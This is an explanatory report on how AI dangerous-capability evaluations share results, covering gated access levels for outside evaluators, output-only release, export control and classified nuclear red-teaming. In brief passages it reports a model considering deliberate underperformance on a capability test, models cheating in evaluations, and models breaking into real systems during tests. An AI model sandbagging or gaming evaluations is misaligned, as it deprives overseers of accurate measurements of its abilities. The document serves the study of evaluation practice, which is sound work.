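# Gated access and output-only release in testing AI for dangerous dual-use capabilities

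## What does a dangerous-capability test produce, and what can be released from it?

A dangerous-capability test is a structured check of whether an AI system can materially help with a severe harm, such as a cyberattack on a power company or the making of a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release. Outside bodies also run them, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

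Testers mostly look for dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that serve both legitimate work and serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps engineers repair them but also helps intruders break in. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the centre's national-security work as assessing models for dual-use capabilities in the cyber, chemical and biological domains, and lists this alongside more ordinary tests of coding and mathematics (NIST, 2026).

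Dangerous-capability tests are awkward to share because, if a model can write a working attack, the record of the test contains one. Yet researchers and regulators have good reasons to check claims that a model is safe or dangerous. Broadly, the people who hold the material can either let approved outsiders use the model or the test under conditions (gated access) or keep both to themselves and release only results (output-only release). What each approach involves depends on what the test produces.

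### One test from start to finish

Take an invented case. A government institute wants to know whether a new model, M, could break into a small company's network without a skilled human guiding it. Its staff follow roughly the order of work in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union. (The guidance is for automatically graded tests in general. The Network leaves the special problems of agents, systems that act over many steps with tools, to other documents, but expects much of its advice to carry over.)

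The institute first decides which system, M, to test. The commercial version refuses many requests about hacking, and a refusal would look like inability. So the institute asks the developer for a helpful-only version, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. M is that version, together with the tools the institute attaches and any safeguards left on.

The staff then write 100 tasks. Each is a practice computer with a planted flaw and a secret string of characters, the "flag", hidden behind it. They use 4 tasks to see how M behaves and 71 to tune the prompts and tools until M performs as well as they can make it, which evaluators call elicitation. They keep the last 25 untouched for the final run because, according to the Network, tuning on the same tasks that produce the reported score is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The staff also set a threshold in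 advance and will treat the capability as present if M solves at least half of the final tasks.

M then tries each of the 25 tasks ten times, which gives 250 transcripts. Each transcript holds the instructions, every command M issued, what the practice machine sent back, and M's final answer. A small program checks the answers for the right flag and finds it in 150, so the raw score is 60%.

Somebody then reads the transcripts and finds that in 15 of the successes M had got the flag from a file the staff left accessible by mistake, without breaking into anything. In ten of the failures, M had still refused the task. Counting the 15 as failures lowers the score to 135 out of 250, or 54%; also counting the refusals as successes would raise it to 58%. The score also depends on which tasks the staff happened to write. If the success rates of the 25 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.35, the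 standard error of the average is 0.35/√25 = 0.07, and a 95% interval around 54% runs from about 40% to 68%.

The 50% threshold falls within that interval, so the verdict depends on judgement as well as the score. One institute might report that M crossed the threshold, while another with the same numbers might report that the test was inconclusive.

Corrections of this size happen. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gathers documented cases from several evaluation groups, including a scoring bug that underestimated one Claude model by 16% and an overly strict grading rule that underestimated another by 17%.

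A real test has the same parts. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on, among other things, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where the attacker's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the full route in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. AISI's verdict was only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access, because the simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

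A month later AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model, had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had finished it in 3 of 10, and with so few attempts the difference could be chance. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range that no model had finished before, and AISI took this as a sign that its estimates can shift without a new model release. A result therefore applies only to the exact version tested, and rerunning the test on another version does not replicate it.

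### What each product gives a researcher and an attacker

The invented institute now holds five things it could release: the tested system, the test items, the transcripts, the scores and the verdict.

A researcher with access to the tested system can repeat the 250 attempts, change the prompts, or replace the institute's tasks with better ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that fuller access reduces false negatives, the cases where a dangerous ability exists and nobody finds it. But an attacker with the same access can use that ability against targets he chooses. The paper mentions, as an extreme case, that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack.

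Test items let a researcher judge whether a test measures what its makers claim. Without them, a score can be hard to interpret. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the safety reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published for three models in spring 2025. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. From the description, Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning, or whether a broad summary would count as a good answer. None of the companies' reports included an example question for any test.

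Test developers have two reasons to keep items private. The first is harm, because a set of weapons questions shows which steps experts think are hard, and the answer key is expert advice. The second is contamination, because public questions may end up in a model's training data and raise its later scores without any gain in ability. Contamination affects harmless tests as well; in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST began a programme built on data that the models have not seen. Neither reason requires keeping everything private. Reed and colleagues think that publishing one example question, redacted if necessary, would keep most of the benefit of secrecy. The release policy of *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how much hazardous biomedical detail models give away, goes further. It makes public the grading rubric, the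 analysis code, the overall results and cleaned-up descriptions of all 24 scenarios, and restricts the prompts and responses that carry sensitive detail.

Transcripts are the hardest output to decide whether to release, because they are the most useful to both researchers and attackers. Researchers can find a misplaced file or a refusal in them, as well as conduct that doesn't affect the score. In one transcript that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose in a capability test, then answered honestly. Evaluators now produce so many transcripts that CAISI uses other AI models to search them for cheating. But the transcript of a successful run also gives an attacker a worked example that shows which approaches failed. Even a failed run may contain 20 good steps out of 32.

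A score gives away much less. Researchers can use it to compare models if they know how the testers got it. Reed and colleagues note that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in OpenAI's report, which used questions with one correct choice. When the test's makers ran their harder version, which asks for every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. So the published figures hid a real improvement. Scores mainly help an attacker choose which system to try. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how well systems resist attempts to get past their safeguards, publishes an overall grade for each system but withholds its results by type of hazard and type of attack. The reason given is that nobody can take back a published result, so each item was judged by its worst realistic harm.

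Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test from which little more than the verdict was released. The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on US arms-export rules, asked models from four leading American developers for technical information about several categories of weapons and other defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably fall under the rules in at least one category. The institute has not said which categories, to avoid helping attackers find the information. Attackers still learn that there is something to look for, while researchers learn barely more than that and have to take the institute's word for it. The testers called the work a proof of concept, and nobody checked the models' answers by building anything.

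### Gated access, output-only release and mixtures of the two

Gated access here means letting approved people use the tested system or the test items, with limits on who they are, what they do, which interface they use and for how long. It can range from typing questions into a chat window to inspecting the model's internal workings. Output-only release means disclosing transcripts, scores or a verdict without letting recipients use the tested system. It can range from a one-line verdict to a full set of transcripts, which may run to millions of words.

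Whoever controls the material can also provide metered outputs, which are limited in number, size, precision or rate. For example, a gated user may be limited to 500 queries a day, and a publisher may release a letter grade instead of the exact percentage.

The idea of gating a model can be traced fairly clearly to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which gave that name to arrangements in which a developer lets people use an AI system without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through the company's own interface. Developers at the time were mostly debating which code and models to publish. Shevlane argued that software is both information and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information. He was writing about deploying AI to ordinary users, and others later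 applied the term to access for evaluators.

His argument against relying on selective disclosure is directly relevant to output-only release. He wrote that disclosing some facts and withholding others works well for information such as the number of warheads a country owns, but badly for know-how, because no amount of know-how allows the good uses and rules out the bad ones. Know-how also spreads easily, and the giver cannot revoke it. For example, Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with the chatbot without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of it.

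By that standard, the five products do not divide neatly between the two regimes. A score or a verdict is a fact about a model, while a transcript or an answer key can contain know-how. An institute that refuses all use of its model but publishes full transcripts may release more know-how than one that lets ten vetted people run queries under supervision.

Releasing a test is also a separate choice from releasing the model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests of dual-use chemical and biological ability, alongside public ones, on Meta's Code World Model, a coding model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Anthropic ran both kinds of test on Claude Opus 4, whose weights it keeps private.

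| Arrangement | Real example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test, open model | Private dual-use tests on Code World Model (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*) | Test the model with other questions, but not reproduce the private scores |
| Open test, hidden model | LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions, on Claude Opus 4 (Reed and colleagues) | Read the questions and try them on other models, but not inspect this one |
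| Both hidden | The 33 bioweapons questions on Claude Opus 4 (Reed and colleagues) | Read the developer's account |

A model can be partly hidden. After Claude Opus 4 was released, anyone could pay to query it with its safeguards in place. That allows some check on the developer's claims, but a weak one if the safeguards mask what the model can do.

### Export control

Testers cannot always choose between the regimes, because some of the material may fall under export control. These rules require a government's permission before certain goods, software or information go to certain foreign destinations or people. The two main sets in the United States are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department runs for dual-use items, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs for defence articles.

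The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. The term also covers foreign governments, international organisations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there.

Under BIS's *Part 734*, releasing controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Talking to the person or letting them see a screen can count as a release. ITAR is broader and treats the release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

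So if a transcript contains controlled information, an evaluator in Maryland who shows it to a British colleague at the next desk may have exported it to the United Kingdom.

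## How does gated access for outside evaluators work, and what does each level let them find?

An outside evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model has to get it from the developer, and the developer sets most of the terms. The institute in the invented case got its helpful-only version of M just by asking, but real evaluators go through a longer process, and every step affects what they can find.

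### From vetting to expiry

The developer first vets the evaluator for competence and the ability to keep secrets. The public, who will rely on the results, also wants evaluators who don't depend on the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires both expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company being assessed. Other ties are harder to avoid. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a lab should have no other significant business with it.

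The evaluator and developer then sign a contract, which usually includes a non-disclosure agreement and may give the developer a say over publication. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up (METR, 2026).

The two sides also agree on an interface, commonly an API, which lets evaluators send text to the model and get text back while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer may insist that evaluators read sensitive documents in a room at its own offices. Access puts the evaluator's secrets at risk as well as the developer's, because test items sent over an API pass through the developer's servers, where the developer could read them.

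The developer then decides which operations to permit. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could query the final version and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also gave METR a setup guide for its coding tool and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not list any access that would let it retrain the model or examine its internals.

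Finally, the developer limits how fast and how long the evaluator can work, and records what she does. Charnock and colleagues recommend several measures that other industries already use. Audit trails show who connected and which files they opened. Under "least privilege", each person sees only what their role requires. Temporary accounts expire on an agreed date. These measures protect the developer, but expiry is a drawback for everyone else, since nobody can repeat a test on a version that is no longer available.

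### What rate limits and safeguards hide

A daily query limit that an ordinary customer would never notice can ruin a capability test. Suppose M's developer allows the institute 500 queries a day. Each attempt at a task takes about 200 queries, because every command M issues requires another query. The 250 attempts then need 50,000 queries, which would take 100 days. If the institute has five days, it can finish only 12 attempts.

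With one attempt at each of 12 tasks and a true success rate of 54%, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/12), or about 0.14. The 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 82%, which makes it nearly useless for judging whether the true rate is above or below a 50% threshold.

Rare successes are even easier to miss, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. If M does something dangerous once in 200 tries on average, 12 attempts have about a 6% chance of showing it, while 250 attempts have about a 71% chance.

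Usage limits can also lower the score, and averaging over more attempts won't correct that. Evaluators short of queries tend to cut long attempts off early, and those are often the ones that matter. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its 32-step network attack. Under a cap of 2 million tokens a day, an attempt of that size would take 50 days.

Safeguards distort results in a different way. If the safeguards on the commercial version of M blocked four attempts in five, its score would fall from 54% to about 11%. But if someone later bypassed the safeguards, or stole the weights and trained the refusals away, M would be as capable as before.

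Besides a helpful-only version, evaluators therefore ask for the option to switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They still need the version with safeguards on, because the public will use that version and testing it is the only way to find out whether the safeguards work. Access to the chain of thought also helps. Charnock and colleagues note that it can show whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or declined to.

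### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues aim to give developers, evaluators and policymakers a common vocabulary for describing access. They divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

Evaluators' access to a model ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. They may also receive information about the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's internal tests and its safeguards. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal tests, a minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts.

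Evaluators can learn things from documents that they couldn't learn by querying a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the reviewers thought that a staff survey in the report had too small a sample and questions too coarse to show much about overall risk.

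The three aspects are poor substitutes for one another. A hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger may be very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has read the whole training set. An evaluator with only four days left can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, AL1 to AL3. They match each level to a phrase in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

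| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with training checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the option to switch off classifiers | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "best practice" |
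| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Adds tool configurations, settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines and full use of the classifiers | Adds the make-up of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and classifier thresholds | More than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

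At AL1, evaluators can vary their prompts, attach tools, run long tasks and compare M with and without its safeguards. They will find most of the obvious abilities this way. False negatives remain because evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on their skill at elicitation. False positives also remain. For example, the 15 flags that M took from a misplaced file would have counted as break-ins if nobody had had time to read the transcripts. The weights are fairly safe at this level, but the developer still exposes the dangerous ability itself, which is the main risk.

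AL2 gives evaluators better measurements by showing them log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the chance a model assigns to a particular next token. Say M gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks ten times gets an estimate with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 14 percentage points. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities gets the 30% figure from a single query, as a log-probability of −1.2 (ln 0.3). This works for short answers but much less well for a 32-step attack, where success also depends on what the network sends back.

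AL2 also allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the evaluator picks. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, which reduces false negatives. It can also create false positives, because an evaluator who trains M on enough worked solutions may teach it a skill it didn't have. The result then shows what M could do if someone else fine-tuned it on the same examples, which matters more if outsiders will be able to fine-tune it.

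The developer discloses more at this level. Log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, such as the width of its internal layers. A leaked list of weak points would help anyone trying to get past the classifiers.

At AL3, evaluators can see the model's activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers, and gradients show how a change in each weight would change the result. With activations, evaluators can train a probe, a small detector for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. They can also alter the activations while the model runs and see whether a hidden ability appears. This access should leave the fewest errors of either kind, although a probe can be wrong too. It also exposes the developer's most valuable secrets. In the worst case, evaluators could reconstruct some of the weights, and they would see how the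 developer selects its training data.

The match with the EU Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and some steps in it are debatable. For example, the Code requires developers to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards when monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that developers probably owe evaluators the same access before release, because the risks and costs are similar. A developer could reply that a leak before release would do it more harm. They also warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with the Code.

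### How much access evaluators get in practice

AL1 is meant to be the minimum level of access, but evaluators have often had less. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 (elsewhere in the paper they say one week). The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given anyone longer than that, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

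Access was better in some respects. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Charnock and colleagues also report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, with details of known weaknesses. Their paper relies on public reports, so some evaluators may have had more access than it records.

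In 2026, for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read the models' chains of thought and reviewed non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside those companies. That summer, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In September, both companies pledged to take in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.

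Anthropic's arrangement with METR started in October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. The six can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

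This doesn't fit neatly into the access levels. The six can follow a model through training and ask the people who built it what went wrong, which tells them more than any amount of querying would. But they can't see the architecture, which some white-box methods may need.

Most outside evaluators at Anthropic get less access. Reuters reports that the company is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. So the evaluator most directly concerned with weapons has the narrowest access for now, though Anthropic has said it may widen that access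 after the review.

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. Both periods are longer than any that Charnock and colleagues found. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which sounds like the white-box work that nobody had yet tried on a closed model. However, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the first assessments are about alignment and safeguards rather than weapons or cyberattacks.

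thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks that the terms fall well short of the pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, they can speak only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's study covers one large training run. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

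Evaluators who depend on conversations also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to deal with third parties.

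The public may learn little even when evaluators have deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR was allowed to say so and to describe in general terms what was missing. Outside readers therefore got something close to an output-only release from the deepest gated access so far.

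### Should evaluators get deeper access?

Much of the argument for going beyond queries comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, rely on it throughout, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view. By their account, *Black-Box Access* argues that querying has proved unreliable for finding hidden triggers and ways past safeguards, while white-box methods give evaluators many more ways to look. Outsiders without technical information also struggle to check what a developer claims about its model.

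Later evidence supports this. In several studies, researchers examined a model's internals and found harmful behaviour that querying had missed. But most of this work used models whose weights anyone can download, and some of those are much weaker than the models companies keep closed. The advantage of access to internals seems likely to carry over to closed models. It is still unclear how large that advantage is for the best of them, compared with careful fine-tuning and a generous query budget.

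Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Deeper access doesn't solve this problem. An evaluator who understands every layer of M still doesn't know how it would perform against a network with a competent defender.

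Developers object mainly on security grounds, because evaluators might leak secrets, misuse a helpful-only model or carry what they have learned to a competitor, perhaps unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can offer many grey-box and some white-box tools through an API without handing over the weights, and can bring evaluators on site for the rest. They note that banks, drug companies and others already manage similar risks with screened staff, escorts and confidentiality agreements. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can also be used to check things about a model without exposing it, but Charnock and colleagues consider them too slow or cumbersome for routine use at scale.

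The reply is plausible, but it rests on analogy, and the paper has no record of how well these measures protect AI developers in particular. Some of the measures also hinder the evaluation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* lists several that labs and evaluators are discussing, including having lab employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. An employee with doubts about a safety decision may be less candid with a colleague watching. And because there are few experts, limiting each to one lab at a time would make evaluations harder to staff.

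One objection to gated access is that both developers and evaluators need staff for it. Developers need engineers to set up access and answer questions, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest using a standard protocol, so that the parties don't renegotiate everything each time, and appointing one person to coordinate.

The shortage among evaluators is harder to fix. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice behind them. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that an employee's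 access brings. Krell would still rather have the arrangement than not. His argument is mainly a reason not to be reassured when the six report no problem in some area, since they may not have got to it.

Charnock and colleagues think none of this justifies staying at AL1. They think frontier developers can clearly provide AL2 now, and that AL3 makes most sense when a model is a large step up or when the decision to release it depends on the test. This seems reasonable, because providing log-probabilities and fine-tuning through an API puts relatively little burden on the developer and addresses the false negatives that matter most. The extra benefit of full white-box access is less certain, and the possible loss is greater.

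### Who goes in, and when?

A small group of evaluators can negotiate access through individual contracts, but that won't work for the thousands of biologists and security engineers who also have good reasons to use dangerous capabilities. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a gate that could handle them automatically. Wybitul starts from the premise that the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A filter that sees only the text can't reliably tell which it is, and anyone can lie in a prompt about who they are.

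In his scheme, experts divide a field into categories by risk, and each category above the lowest requires a credential. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for a common gene-editing technique require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category and the system checks whether the user holds the right credential. If not, the system can refuse and name the missing credential, or log the exchange for closer review when the classifier is unsure.

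Existing services can verify an identity for under $2 a person, so the cheaper checks are easy to add. Classifying the answers is harder. Wybitul considers training a separate model for each level of clearance, which would be robust but impractical. He also sketches a single model that keeps sensitive knowledge in separable modules that users without clearance can't reach, but nobody has built one for this purpose. The remaining option is the kind of classifier companies already run, which tends to be weaker than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit that difference.

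The case for the scheme is strongest where a model already refuses. A legitimate virologist who gets a refusal today could get an answer after showing a certificate, and nobody else would lose anything. The scheme is more of a burden where the model now answers freely, because some users would have to verify themselves for the first time. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but that is an average across all users, and for someone who works on pathogens all day it would affect nearly every query.

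He acknowledges other limits. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that honest users need. Certificates available in one country may not exist in another, and a system that links users' names to their questions could be used for surveillance. A credential is also better evidence of training than of intentions, and a trained person who means harm is probably the most dangerous user. For evaluators, the scheme would be useful mainly for narrowing access. A team testing M's ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example, could have the cyber restrictions lifted while the biological ones stayed in place.

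*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines the timing of access. In its economic model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. A policymaker can give the bank the AI model early, which creates a defensive window for repairs. The policymaker can also make the bank liable for some or all of the harm from a breach, which determines how hard the bank works during that window.

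Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, under which the bank would bear the whole cost of its carelessness, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws will hurry to find one first.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen when there is no window. A breach would cost $10 million, and a thorough search would cost the bank $1 million. If the attacker works at his normal pace, the search cuts the chance of a breach from 20% to 8%, which saves $1.2 million on average, so a fully liable bank searches. But the attacker expects the search and hurries, which raises the chance to 12%. (The bank still prefers to search, assuming a hurried attack on unsearched software would succeed 25% of the time.) The expected total is $1 million for the search plus $1.2 million in harm, or $2.2 million. A bank liable for half the harm would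 save only $0.6 million by searching, so it doesn't search, and the attacker has no reason to hurry. The expected total is then 20% of $10 million, or $2 million, which is $200,000 less than under full liability.

A defensive window weakens this effect because the attacker can't use the AI model until the window closes. A longer window therefore never lowers the best level of liability and may raise it, and with a long enough window full liability is best. But delay also makes everyone else wait for a useful product. When Gans lets the policymaker choose both the window and the liability, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access or release it at once. The more valuable general availability is, the stronger the case can be for a shorter window and weaker liability. If AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the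 window need not get longer.

These results hold when the bank's initial exposure is small enough, which is probably not the case for many organisations with old software. They also depend on the gate keeping attackers out during the window. Still, the set-up resembles Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders. Kutler and Weldon (2026) report that the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

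*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a similar contest but adds the AI lab as a third player. The lab first commits to a release policy, weighing its profits against everyone's security, and the defender and attacker then respond. This is closer to how release decisions are made now, because the developer chooses the window. Neither model includes an evaluator, so neither covers how long to test before the window opens.

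## When can evaluators release only the results?

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to deny outsiders access to both the tested system and the test items. The material may be classified or hazardous, the test may stop working once models have trained on it, or the details may expose a company's secrets or a software flaw. These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy for different lengths of time, and few of them justify withholding everything.

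### Classified knowledge

A private company can't easily judge whether its model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because much of the knowledge needed is secret. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. That October, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), President Biden called on the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

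According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of them. NNSA staff then listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations.

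The two sides still had to check that the classifier worked without revealing the NNSA's secrets or Anthropic's users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated over 300 more of its own, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. They repeated this several times to make the classifier more precise.

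In this case the government's testers could use the model, and the developer had to work from what they chose to share. The public got less information than the developer. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of the whole set correctly. The company left out the indicators, the prompts and the red team's findings, so its account contains no verdict on whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

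The three percentages do allow a rough check of the false-alarm rate. Since the classifier raised no false alarms, all its errors were harmful prompts it missed. Those errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were harmful. A set of 300 would then contain only about 80 benign prompts. When a test produces no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of benign prompts, which here is almost 4%. At that rate, 10,000 innocent conversations about nuclear topics would produce nearly 400 false alarms.

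Once in use, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, although Anthropic had taken the result as a sign that it would not flag legitimate discussions. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

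Classification is the strongest reason to release only the results, because evaluators can't legally publish classified details. Sometimes even the verdict on a model's answer can be classified. Several competing accounts of how to build a device may already be public, and an official who confirms that a model gave the right one reveals which account to trust. But classification doesn't cover facts such as how many benign prompts were used to test a classifier that a company runs on its own traffic.

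### Hazardous test items

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry isn't classified, so test writers have to decide for themselves what to publish. Two well-known tests show the main options.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, and its makers publish scores but keep the questions from the public. Developers use it in decisions about release. Anthropic, for example, used it to assess whether Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, the company's threshold for meaningfully helping someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the technical report published with it, credits the nonprofit Center for AI Safety with contributing to the evaluation. Readers of such a report can compare models by score, but they have to trust the test's makers that the questions are good.

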